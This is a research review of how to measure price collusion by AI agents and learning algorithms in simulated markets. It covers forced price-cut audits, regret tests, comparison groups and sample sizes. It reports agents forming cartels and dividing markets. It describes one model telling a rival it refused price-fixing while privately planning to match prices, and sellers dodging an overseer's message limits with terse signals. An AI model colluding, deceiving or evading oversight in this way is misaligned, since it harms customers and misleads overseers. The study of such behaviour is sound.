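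Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in the company's internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Comparing models reliably takes more runs than this, because a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, and the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than double. It therefore sent more than twelve times as many coordination emails, although it formed cartels in only about twice as many runs. The run is the better unit for comparison because one agent can repeat the same proposal throughout the simulated year.

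The Arena is useful for seeing whether agents collude unprompted, but poorly suited to measuring how much collusion costs customers. It has no calculated Nash price, and demand varies with the weather, the season and the day of the week. Nobody can tell how far $2.14 was above the competitive price, or whether customers paid more in the games with cartels than in the games without.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) used a much simpler market, a price-setting game with three to eight agents. Each agent bought at the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private back-channel, the agents explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches, which amounts to dividing up the market.

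When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too. However, firms with the same cost and identical products would also charge the same price under full competition, at or just above 10. Whether the matching was collusive depends on the price, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't say how many games it ran. Copies of one model may also match without coordinating. In a software project described in the same post, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name.

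### What messages add and what they miss

Messages can provide evidence of an agreement that prices alone do not. Sol made a proposal and its rivals accepted, which looks very much like an agreement, even though Sol undercut it immediately. Without the messages, observers would have seen only three firms charging about $2.15 and would have disagreed about why.

Messages alone can also make an agent look less collusive than its private plans suggest. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a game in which Fable 5 wrote to a rival that it would not enter "any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A judge that saw only the emails would record a refusal, while one that also saw the private notes might record collusion. A court might still find no agreement, because firms may generally match a rival's price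 on their own initiative. A study should therefore report agreements, private plans and prices separately. Testing whether agents act on their written plans requires a forced price cut.

The harder problem is that the channel may encourage the collusion it is meant to help detect. Agrawal and colleagues say they expected capable models to take the channel as an implicit nudge towards collusion. Their prompt strengthens that nudge slightly, because although a seller may leave the message blank, the preceding line is an instruction to plan "the message you are about to send". Since the sellers have nothing to trade with one another, price is the obvious subject for a message.

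Their design can show whether merely having a chat channel changes behaviour. Messages written in the first round arrive only in the second, so first-round asks can't reflect anything another seller wrote. If those asks are higher with chat than without, the channel's presence has had an effect. A designer could extend the comparison with a dead channel, where agents read the same prompt but their messages never arrive. A price rise with the dead channel would have to come from suggestion, and any further rise with a working channel would come from the exchange of messages. The comparison becomes less reliable in later rounds because agents may take silence for a refusal.

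Giving the channel an ordinary use also weakens the suggestion. Arena agents can buy stock from one another, so they have a reason to message each other that is unrelated to price fixing.

### Offered, required or restricted by a rule

An optional communication channel is the best test of whether agents tend to collude, because an agent has to decide to write, choose the subject and find a willing partner. The study should record which agents proposed collusion, accepted, refused or stayed silent, because a market-wide average would hide one agent that repeatedly tries to organise it.

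If every agent must send a message every round, an agent may propose a price only because it has to send something. Such a test therefore gives better evidence of whether agents can reach an agreement than of whether they would seek one. It is still useful for comparing models that differ as much in talkativeness as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, because it equalises the number of messages. None of these experiments compared an optional channel with a compulsory one.

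The evidence on antitrust rules is also thin. The overseer condition in the metals auction combined a warning, surveillance and a limit on message length. Trade prices fell from 90.52 to 86.24, but any of the three could have caused the drop. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate after the limit took effect, with messages such as "wait" or a single downward arrow. With the CEO message also present, the overseer made almost no difference to prices. The LessWrong post proposes adding a plain rule to comply with antitrust law and not coordinate prices, but leaves testing it to future work. A similar prohibition did not reduce collusion in the Bracale Syrnikov experiment.

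A rule may also affect models differently. Opus 5 had thought of the Sherman Act by itself, so a rule would give it an instruction but no new information. Opus 5.5 already refused, so a rule might not change its behavior. A model like Fable 5 might stop writing about prices but keep matching them.

To separate these effects, a designer can run the same market with no communication channel, an optional one and a compulsory one, each with and without the rule. Markets without a channel should also be tested with the rule because it can change prices directly, as it did for Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5 mini agents. The warning should stay the same in every condition that includes it, and surveillance and fines should be tested in separate conditions, so that a fall in prices has only one possible cause.

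## Tests that force a price cut and watch the reply

Whether agents collude in Harrington's narrow sense depends on how they would respond to a price cut, but no cut occurs while they hold a high price steadily. Calvano and colleagues forced such cuts on trained Q-learning programs. Tran and Yu have extended the method to language models, whose answers to the same prompt can vary.

### The audit step by step

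Tran and Yu pause a market partway through a session and copy everything that could affect later prices: the price history, the agents' notes and the random seeds used to sample each model's answers. In the copy, they replace one agent's next price with a lower one, either 10 per cent below its current price or the price that would earn it the most in that period. Both markets then continue for several periods. Because the markets differ only in the forced cut, any later difference between them comes from the cut.

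The first result is the rival's response, measured one period after the cut:

$$R = \frac{\text{rival's price in the original} - \text{rival's price in the copy}}{\text{size of the forced cut}}.$$

The second result is the cheater's gain, its discounted profit in the copy minus its profit in the original.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the researcher forces one of them, the cheater, down to 1.63 for one period. In the two-firm logit market, the cheater earns 0.37 in that period instead of 0.33. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period, it has matched the cut in full and $R$ is 1. The cheater, now back at 1.81, then earns only 0.23. The table shows how the outcome depends on the rival's reply, assuming that both firms return to 1.81 afterwards. Gains are in units of one period's Nash profit and are calculated with a discount factor of 0.95.

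| Rival's reply | Rival's next price | Response per unit | Cheater's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cut | 1.81 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Follows as far as current profit justifies | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Matches the cut | 1.63 | 1 | −0.24 |
| Charges the Nash price | 1.47 | 1.9 | −0.57 |

The second row is the benchmark for judging a response. A firm that cares only about current profit would charge about 1.62 against a rival at 1.81, and about 1.54 against a rival at 1.63. So when the rival cuts its price by 0.18, the firm's most profitable price falls by 0.08. Tran and Yu calculate this benchmark for each market they test, and usually find a cut of between 0.29 and 0.44 per unit of the rival's cut. Only a response clearly above the benchmark suggests punishment.

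The last column shows why the cheater's profit is a weaker test. In this example, the price cut only breaks even against a rival that ignores the future, so a small loss doesn't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel.

When Tran and Yu copied a trading market with shared seeds and forced no change, models run on their own machines gave identical answers in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. Models reached through OpenAI's service, which follows seeds only approximately, did so in 23 to 45 per cent. The average difference between the unchanged copies was still close to zero, so approximate seeding adds noise but no visible bias. Any study that uses a commercial model should first compare unchanged copies in this way.

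### What the controls rule out

A strong response to a price cut could still be a habit unrelated to protecting future profits. To test this, Tran and Yu run placebo conditions in which the prompt says that only the current period's profit counts, so agents have no reason to punish. In response to the most profitable cut, Qwen3-32B, an open model, lowered its own price by 0.51 for each unit of the cut, slightly more than current profit would justify. With the placebo prompt, it lowered its price by 0.48 per unit, so the excess was probably not punishment.

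Changing the currency unit leaves the price index of every equilibrium unchanged, so it tests whether an agent's price comes from the market or from the numerals in the prompt. Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten for six open models, one of which they ran both with and without reasoning, and the index changed in six of the seven cases. Mistral-7B's index fell from 0.75 to 0.09, so a researcher who tested only one unit would have judged its prices highly collusive or competitive depending on which unit they chose.

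Changing the unit also showed that one agent only looked competitive. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against copies of itself, and it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the Nash markup of 0.47. When the new unit raised the cost to 10 and the Nash markup to 4.73, the agent still added about 0.50. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an agent that always charges twice its cost gets the same index in any currency.

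Running the audit on agents ordered to punish shows whether it can detect punishment. Qwen3-8B agents were told to answer any cut from the monopoly price with one period at the Nash price. The most profitable cut from the monopoly price of 1.93 is to 1.66, and a drop from 1.93 to the Nash price of 1.47 is 1.72 times as large. The audit measured a response of 1.72, matching that ratio. Without a success like this, a response of zero from other agents could mean that the test was broken.

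It is also useful to force a price rise. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's tests, the Q-learning programs lowered their prices almost as sharply after a rival's price rise as after a cut, so they were not reacting specifically to cheating.

### Which agents punish

The table shows the results for untrained language models and for Q-learning programs. The forced cut was 10 per cent for the language models and the most profitable cut for the programs. GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models used the prompts from Fish and colleagues, while the other language models used a simpler prompt.

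| Agents | Price index | Response per unit | Cheater's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.73 | 1.3 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | 1.01 | −0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.43 | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | 0.42 | −0.28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 0.14 | +0.98 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | 0.06 | +0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.82 | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | 0.02 | −0.36 |

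Among the language models, only GPT-5.2 responded to a price cut clearly more strongly than the benchmark. Phi-4 and Mistral-7B kept prices close to the monopoly level, but a rival could have undercut them and met little or no reaction. Cuts against the gpt-oss models and OLMo-2-13B lost money because prices were already near the Nash level, where undercutting is unprofitable even if nobody responds.

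GPT-5.2 reliably matched price cuts but did not reliably reach a profitable price. Tran and Yu ran eight sessions of 100 periods. Two pairs settled at cartel-like prices, with indices of 0.75 and 0.88, and earned about one and a half times the Nash profit. Another pair held a price so far above the monopoly level that it earned only 0.61 times the Nash profit. In a fourth session the two firms' prices ended far apart, two more pairs settled at low prices, and prices in the last two sessions were still falling at the end. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash level, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.87 to 1.41.

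The average gain from cutting against GPT-5.2 was also uncertain, at −0.49 with a margin of error of 0.62. Tran and Yu therefore forced six more cuts in each of the two cartel-like sessions. The rival matched the cuts almost exactly, and the cheater lost an average of 0.28 in one session and 0.41 in the other. Tran and Yu picked these sessions after seeing the prices, so the repeat shows that GPT-5.2 can enforce a cartel-like price but not how often it does.

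One of these sessions also provided the best evidence that the matching served a purpose. The agents had settled at 1.81, and one had written that it aimed at "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Tran and Yu rebuilt the market with the same history and notes but changed the objective so that only current profit counted. The rival now lowered its price by 0.40 for each unit of a cut, about what current profit justifies. The notes still contained the old plan, yet the agent matched cuts in full only when future profit counted. This comparison rests on four cuts in one session and should be repeated on a larger scale.

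Matching is a mild punishment, since the rival goes no lower than the cheater did. It can still be effective, as price-matching guarantees were in Engel's survey of human experiments.

Tran and Yu found even less punishment in their simulated asset market. They ran 140 tests on language-model traders that had not been told to punish, and two tests showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. The Q-learning traders restricted their orders almost as much as a cartel would, but they never reacted when a rival traded more. Random orders from other traders had made large trades look bad during learning, and the programs had stopped trying large trades too early.

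### Equal profits with and without enforcement

The clearest case for the audit is two sets of agents that earned the same cartel profits. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more profit. Some agents trained against a program that copied their previous price. An agent that undercut the program gained customers for one period, but then the program matched the lower price, so the agents learned to keep their prices high. The program never cut its price first, so the agents got no practice responding to a cut.

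Other agents trained against a cheater that charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of the periods. They learned to copy the cheater's last price.

Tran and Yu then paired agents of each kind with copies of themselves. Both kinds charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price to 1.80, the two kinds responded differently. Agents trained with the price-copying partner had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish, so they ignored the cut, and the firm that made it gained 0.39 of a period's Nash profit. In the first training run against the cheating program, the agents matched the cut in full, and the firm that made it lost 0.18 of a period's Nash profit.

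Prices and profits could not have revealed this difference. Nor could a statistical analysis of how the firms react to each other, because the firms charged the same price in nearly every period. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, the audit correctly identified the one that enforced the price.

The enforcement was fragile. Only four of the nine training runs against the cheater produced pairs that kept prices high and made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable, and two of those four did so narrowly. At 2.00 the firms were charging slightly more than the monopoly price, so cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them. Cuts of 20 per cent lost money. A 10 per cent cut gained 0.395 in the first period and lost 0.434 in the second if the rival fully matched it, so a single match deters the cut only if the discount factor is above 0.91. A test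 that uses one size of cut could therefore find that the same pair deters cheating or that it doesn't, depending on the size chosen, so a study should try several.

The agents never learned to exploit a weakness in their training partner, the cheater. It would have stopped cheating for ten periods if an agent had replied with a price at least 0.10 below both the Nash price and the cheater's own. Over a 16-period game, that reply would have earned about 5 per cent more than matching. But in each training run, the agents tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies, too rarely to learn from it. Q-learning programs, which try every price and had about thirty times as much experience, found it in 49 of 50 runs.

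Tran and Yu next replaced one reply in ten with this very low price during training. In all four of these runs, the agents learned to start price wars. In three of them, however, the agents later did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced the low price, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. An audit should therefore start from several situations, including some that never arose in training.

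### What a one-period cut can miss

A rival might tolerate a brief price cut but punish a longer one, and a test that restores the old price after one period would miss this. A test can also err in the other direction, because an unprofitable cut does not prove that the agents are in a collusive equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learning programs deterred one-period cuts but not better-planned deviations. Longer forced cuts would help with both problems. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible strategy against an agent, but this is impractical when the agent is a language model with notes and a long history.

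The tests also covered a narrow range of models. The trained agents had at most 4 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model Tran and Yu audited in the pricing game. They can't tell whether its matching came from the model itself or from the notes that the Fish design asks it to keep. At the same reasoning effort and with the same kind of notes, gpt-oss-20b did not punish.

The method also requires the researcher to copy the whole market. This is easy when the market is a short program and the agent's memory is a text file. It is harder when an agent stores information elsewhere or deals with outside systems, because the copy would start from a different state. For agents that can't be copied, Tran and Yu suggest building a replica of the market or comparing forced cuts across similar markets, though the results are less precise.

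### Inferring punishment from prices and plans

Fish and colleagues did not force any price cuts, but they considered GPT-4's coefficient of 0.10 on the rival's previous price, under the profit prompt, consistent with rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu ran the same analysis on gpt-oss-20b. When the model was told to ignore future profit, its coefficient was 0.21, about twice GPT-4's, although it had no reason to punish. With normal instructions and high reasoning effort, its coefficient was 0.11, close to GPT-4's, but it lowered its price by only 0.05 for each unit of a forced cut. A positive coefficient is therefore poor evidence of punishment. GPT-4 may still have punished price cuts, since Tran and Yu did not test it and GPT-5.2 does match cuts under the same prompt.

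What agents write about their strategy is also weak evidence of what they would do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and retaliated, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning mentioned them in about 15 per cent and did not retaliate. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send messages, about four in five of the relevant messages proposed acting together, but none threatened a trader who deviated, and no trader responded to a forced deviation.

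A researcher can test whether a written plan affects prices by changing the plan, which Fish and colleagues call implantation. They returned to a saved point in a finished session, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. They did this with three sentences in 42 sessions, for both agents and for each of periods 2 to 13, which gives 3,024 observations. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 0.09 on the price index. Fish and colleagues describe this as about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, though with a markup of 0.93 it is closer to 4 per cent.

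The increase was 0.058 under the undercutting prompt and 0.020 under the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues suggest that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, so the sentence had less effect on them.

Fish and colleagues also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, in case the notes contradicted the new plan, so the missing notes could explain part of the price change. In a second experiment, they erased the same notes but planted sentences about undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038 across 4,032 observations. Since the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, their content must have mattered. Planting a neutral sentence would show how much the erasure contributed.

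These experiments show that a fear of price wars can raise an agent's next price, but not that the rival would have started one. Combining implantation with forced cuts would help, because planting a plan to match cuts just before forcing one would show whether the agent carries out the threat.

### Resuming a saved market with a new firm

A saved market can also show whether collusion depends on the particular agents in it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, let pairs of agents start colluding, saved their histories, and resumed each history with one thing changed. Each changed run can be compared with an unchanged run that has the same history.

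In Cahyono's main experiment, two agents checked each other's code rather than competing in a market. A rule let them approve a partner's work only after reading its full log, but the log was always too long for the messages they could send, and the reward favoured approval. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents approved anyway. When one GPT-6-Luna agent was replaced with a fresh copy and the reward stayed in place, the pair colluded again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. The agent that stayed kept approving, so the pair colluded again as soon as the newcomer also approved.

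Cahyono's market pilot could not show whether a price cartel survives a change of firm in the same way. Five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents played the two-firm logit market for 30 periods with Fish and colleagues' profit prompt. Three pairs colluded by Cahyono's definition, with both prices between about 1.70 and 2.31, and the other two stayed above the monopoly price. Cahyono then resumed the three colluding markets for ten periods each.

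| Firms after the restart | Periods with both prices in the collusive range |
|---|---|
| Both original firms | 30 of 30 |
| One original, one fresh | 9 of 30 |
| Both fresh | 1 of 30 |

When a fresh agent replaced a firm in a cartel, it opened near the price ceiling in its prompt, which was above the monopoly price. Prices therefore rose out of the collusive range, which made it look as if the replacement had broken up the cartel. For such a test to be informative, a designer first has to find a model and a price ceiling with which pairs of fresh agents charge roughly the Nash price.

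Cahyono ran into a different problem with a version of Agrawal and colleagues' metals auction. In five sessions, sellers kept asking the last price for ten rounds no matter what changed, even after losing their memories and chat history. They copied the price from the public record of trades, which they could still read. Erasing an agent's notes therefore doesn't fully reset it if the market history remains visible. Sellers in that auction also had little reason to undercut each other, because there was a buyer for every seller.

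### Auditing a firm by its regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, audit a seller by its calibrated regret, which requires neither a forced price cut nor a copied market. Calibrated regret is the extra profit per period that the seller could have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one on the same occasions, while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller that competes well should have almost no regret in the long run.

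In the two-firm logit market, a firm that charges the Nash price against a rival at the Nash price has zero regret. If both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.93, each has a regret of 0.074, the amount it would have gained by undercutting to 1.66. The calculation ignores retaliation by design, so a firm that avoids undercutting because it fears a price war shows high regret.

In a simulated market, the researcher knows the demand function and can calculate regret exactly. An auditor with only a seller's records cannot see how much the seller would have sold at other prices, so the pricing program has to keep extra data. The test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* sets a target level of regret. A seller at or below the target should pass with high probability if its records are complete, and one whose estimated regret is at least twice the target should fail with high probability.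 The test does not guarantee a result for sellers in between.

Regret does not show whether firms are enforcing a high price. Tran and Yu's two kinds of trained pair both charged 2.00, which gave each firm a regret of about 0.10, but only one kind matched a price cut. High regret can also come from charging too little. Two firms that both charge 1.15, well below the Nash price, each have a regret of about 0.03. A regret audit is an easy way to find sessions worth testing with a forced price cut, as long as the researcher also checks the prices.

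Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, base the test on the highest calibrated regret compatible with the seller's data. They explain that a simpler measure, which only requires a pricing program to do as well as the best single fixed price, is not enough because an opponent can manipulate the program into charging supracompetitive prices while it still passes.

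Their refined audit has its own weakness, because a program can pass it by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. In the logit market, when both firms charge the monopoly price, each would have zero regret if its unit cost were 1.53 instead of 1.00. A researcher running a simulated market sets the cost and so can use the true figure.

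## Choosing comparison groups and sample sizes

A price index of 0.5 is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people or a simple pricing program might have reached the same level in that market. Which group a study needs depends on its question.

| Compare the agents with | Question answered |
|---|---|
| People in the same market | Would prices rise if firms replaced their staff with these agents? |
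| A simple pricing algorithm | Do the agents collude more than older software would? |
| The same model against a rival with a fixed price | Do the agents' high prices depend on how rivals react? |
| The same model as a monopolist | Can the model find a profitable price at all? |

### Checking that the agents can price

It makes sense to run the monopoly test first because it takes the fewest resources. Fish and colleagues used it to screen their models. In the logit market with the usual values, a lone seller of one product maximizes profit at a price of 1.80, not at the two-product monopoly price of 1.93.

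Keppo and colleagues checked that their agents came within 5 per cent of the monopoly price and of the one-round Nash price. This standard is looser than it sounds, because in the two-firm market 5 per cent of the Nash price is 0.07, about a sixth of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Agents could therefore produce a price index of 0.16 through error alone, without colluding. The short-sighted pairs were more accurate than the standard required, and their average price equalled the Nash price. A study should report the error on the price index as well as in per cent.

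A rival with a fixed price helps test whether an agent keeps its prices high because it fears retaliation. If the rival always charges 1.93, the agent earns the most at 1.66, and it risks nothing by undercutting because the rival never reacts. An agent that still charges 1.93 gives up 18 per cent of the profit it could have earned, which suggests that fear of retaliation doesn't explain its high prices elsewhere. The agent has to know that the rival's price is fixed, though, so the prompt should include this in at least one condition.

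*EconEvals*, a 2025 set of economic tests for language models by Fish and colleagues, includes a competence check in its scoring. One test scores a model's collusiveness, meaning where its choices fall between competing and colluding. It also scores how consistent those choices are and how well the model performs the same task when given a single clear goal. The collusiveness score means little if the model does badly on the other two measures.

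A model can also look more competent than it is if it already knows the game. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that language models play famous games well because their training data include textbooks with the solutions. Many papers have used the standard logit market, so a competence check should also include some unusual cost and demand values.

### Simple algorithms

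How collusive a language model looks depends on which simple algorithm it is compared with. Bichler and colleagues paired seven learning algorithms with one another and with themselves in a two-firm market for identical products. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive region. Two copies of UCB, an algorithm that tends to choose prices whose profits are still uncertain, stayed near the price ceiling, so a language model would look quite competitive compared with them but quite collusive compared with most of the other algorithms.

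How fast the comparison algorithms learn also matters. Pairs that learned only from their own profits needed a median of 600,000 periods to become competitive, while pairs that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned took fewer than 10,000. A typical session with language models lasts 200 or 300 periods, so an untrained algorithm would still be choosing prices almost at random when the session ended. Bichler and colleagues' language models earned more than the slower learners partly by exploiting this near-random pricing, and the advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price. Since language-model agents usually see that price too, the faster algorithms are the fairer comparison.

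### People and algorithms in one design

The markets in Engel's survey and the other human experiments differ from those in most AI studies, so comparing human scores with those of AI agents is risky. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) put people and trained Q-learning programs in the same market, the one with whole-number prices that Normann and colleagues later used to study delegation. Werner used a price of 1 as the competitive benchmark, and the monopoly price was 4. Participants played three games with different partners, and after each round there was a 95 per cent chance of another. The table shows average market prices.

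| Firms | People only | One program | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

Pairs of programs came very close to the monopoly price, while pairs of people got about halfway. With three firms, the comparison depends on how much practice people have had. Groups of three people averaged a price of 1.57 in their first game and 2.40 in their third, slightly above the programs' 2.26. If people had played only one game, the programs would have appeared to collude more at both market sizes.

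Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found nearly the opposite in the prisoner's dilemma. They compared people with Q-learning programs in 12 versions of the game, which differed in the discount factor and the reward for cooperating. With standard training settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all 12, and significantly more in eight. When the programs explored much more during training, they cooperated slightly more than people in two versions, both with a discount factor of 0.95.

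The amount of exploration may explain much of the disagreement. Exploration reversed the result in two versions, one of which has the same Friedman index as Werner's two-firm market, 1.5. In that version, people cooperated 27 percentage points more than programs with standard exploration and 2 points less than programs that explored a lot. Werner's programs explored for about as long as any in the range tested. Exploration can't be the whole explanation, because Werner reports similar results for other training settings, and choosing among six prices also differs from choosing between two actions. A study should still say how long its programs trained and how much they explored, because "Q-learning" alone is too broad a description of a comparison group.

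### Markets that mix people and programs

In Werner's three-firm markets, the average price was 1.86 with three people and 1.32 when a program replaced one of them, though the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.07). Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, also replaced one of three people with a program and found significantly higher prices.

The two programs returned to high prices under different conditions. Werner's charged the monopoly price only after a round in which all three firms had charged 4 or all had charged 1. Otherwise it charged 1 as punishment, and two people who didn't know this rule could easily keep it at that price. Normann and Sternberg's program played a version of tit-for-tat with two prices, high and low. It started high, then charged the high price with a probability equal to the share of its rivals that had just done so. If one of its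 two human rivals tried to cooperate by charging the high price, the program did the same in the next round half the time. The firm that used it earned less than its rivals, much like the price leader in Lee's markets.

Both studies paid the program's profits to a participant who made no decisions. Otherwise, people might have undercut the program more readily because nobody would lose money. Designers of mixed markets with language models should do the same. They also have to decide what to tell participants. Normann and Sternberg found no significant difference between participants who knew whether a program was present and those who didn't. But Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that people's cooperation depended on the type of opponent and its strategy, so it is safest to vary what participants are told.

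### Language models and people

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 auction experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models as the traders. The 11 buyers and 11 sellers each knew only their own value or cost. In theory, they should make six trades per round at $2.00. The table shows the last of five rounds, averaged over ten runs for each model. Price error is the typical distance of a trade from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

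| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human subjects | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% |

None of the models fully converged to the competitive price, though the smallest came closest. Gemini's average price was 12 per cent above it, and GPT-5.4's was 9 per cent below. Struski and colleagues point out that this lack of convergence makes high prices harder to attribute to collusion. An auction study such as Agrawal and colleagues' metals market therefore needs comparison runs in which the same model trades without any opportunity to collude, because the theoretical price poorly predicts what its agents would do. The human benchmark is also weak because it comes from a single experiment.

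The most closely matched comparison of people and language models in price-setting is *Bertrand_AI* (Lee, 2026). This dataset comes from repeating a human experiment by Lee and Hoffman with language models, using three sellers and six conditions that varied how often they could chat. Half of the groups combined Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and the other half used three copies of Gemini. Each of the 12 combinations of chat condition and group type has 20 groups, and the records include every price, every message and a one-sentence reason for each price.

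The description dates the data collection to March and April 2025, which can't be right because Anthropic released its first Claude 4 models in May 2025 and Sonnet 4.6 later still. The dataset appeared in May 2026, so the year should probably be 2026. Anyone who uses the data should confirm the collection dates first, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. The dataset contains only raw records, so it doesn't yet show whether models respond to chat as people do.

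Teo's review lists 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, though its table marks two as having no human group, including Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment. Many of the others took their human figures from earlier publications. The review concludes that models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than people, but this is broad enough to fit most possible differences. The clearest numerical contrast, 65 per cent cooperation against 37 per cent for people in a single prisoner's dilemma, comes from GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. These studies cannot show whether current models collude more than people do in an oligopoly.

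### One market, one observation

Lee's dataset has 21,600 recorded prices but only 240 independent groups. Firms in the same group react to one another, and each period's prices depend on the previous period's, so each group counts as one observation however long its session runs.

In the four-firm experiment, Lee measured how much the periods of a session resemble each other. Each session supplied three profit indices, one for each of three blocks of 50 periods. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in these scores that lies between sessions rather than within them. With $n$ sessions and $m$ scores from each, the data are worth about

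$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent scores. In the DeepSeek markets, $\rho$ was 0.89, so 60 scores from 20 sessions were worth about 22. Across all of Lee's markets it ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, which gives between 20 and 24.

Fish and colleagues used only one firm from each session when they compared prices under their two prompts, so that the observations were independent. Averaging the two firms' prices would have been slightly better because it uses all the data. Their test of planted sentences about price wars is less careful. It appears to treat 3,024 prices from 42 sessions as separate observations, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence.

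Sometimes even a single session is too small to count as an independent observation. Werner's 60 participants in two-person markets met different partners in each game, and people who had met could influence each other's later play. Werner therefore put them in groups of six and counted each group as one observation, for a total of ten. Agents that carry their notes from one market to the next need to be grouped in the same way.

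Sessions are also grouped by prompt wording. Suppose a study runs 20 sessions with each of five wordings, and half of the variation in scores lies between wordings. By the same formula, the 100 sessions provide only about as much information as ten independent sessions for estimating how the model behaves under prompts in general. Adding wordings would improve that estimate far more than adding sessions per wording.

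### When the average describes nobody

Lee's 20 DeepSeek markets had an average profit index of 0.24. Ten of them ended near Nash, five near monopoly and five in between, so the average describes few of them well. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, similarly criticises Q-learning studies for using averages that hide distinct prices and cycles. Some of Kasberger and colleagues' programs cooperated only after a round in which both had defected, so pairs of them alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A cooperation rate of 50 per cent could therefore mean that every pair alternates, or that half of the pairs always cooperate and half never do.

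Clustering affects significance tests too. Kasberger and colleagues found no significant difference in one comparison where people cooperated 41 points more than programs, but a highly significant difference in another where programs cooperated 2 points more than people. Their test compares the ranking of outcomes rather than the averages. The programs' outcomes were probably scattered above and below those of the human groups in the first comparison, and bunched just above most of them in the second. A plot with one dot per session would show this.

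Some markets never settle. Lee counted a market as settled if no firm changed its price by more than 0.005 in at least 45 of the last 50 periods. Only five of the 20 markets with all four models met this standard, and their average profit index was 0.02 over the last 50 periods but 0.15 over the last 100. The Claude markets, nearly all of which settled, averaged 0.79 and 0.80.

It is better to keep unsettled sessions, report how many there were, and show the result for more than one scoring window. Dropping them would have removed all 20 of Lee's GPT-only markets, and with them the evidence of that model's most distinctive behaviour. Lee also chose not to end sessions early once prices looked stable, because the pilot had shown that this would cut off late changes more often for some models than for others.

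### How many sessions

With few sessions, an observed rate of collusion is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The table gives exact 95 per cent intervals for some results from earlier experiments.

| Result | Count | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arena games in which Claude Opus 5.5 joined a cartel | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |
| Arena games in which Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel | 6 of 6 | 54–100% |
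| GPT-5.2 pairs that settled at cartel-like prices | 2 of 8 | 3–65% |
| GPT-5 nano markets that settled | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| Claude markets that ended near monopoly profit | 17 of 20 | 62–97% |

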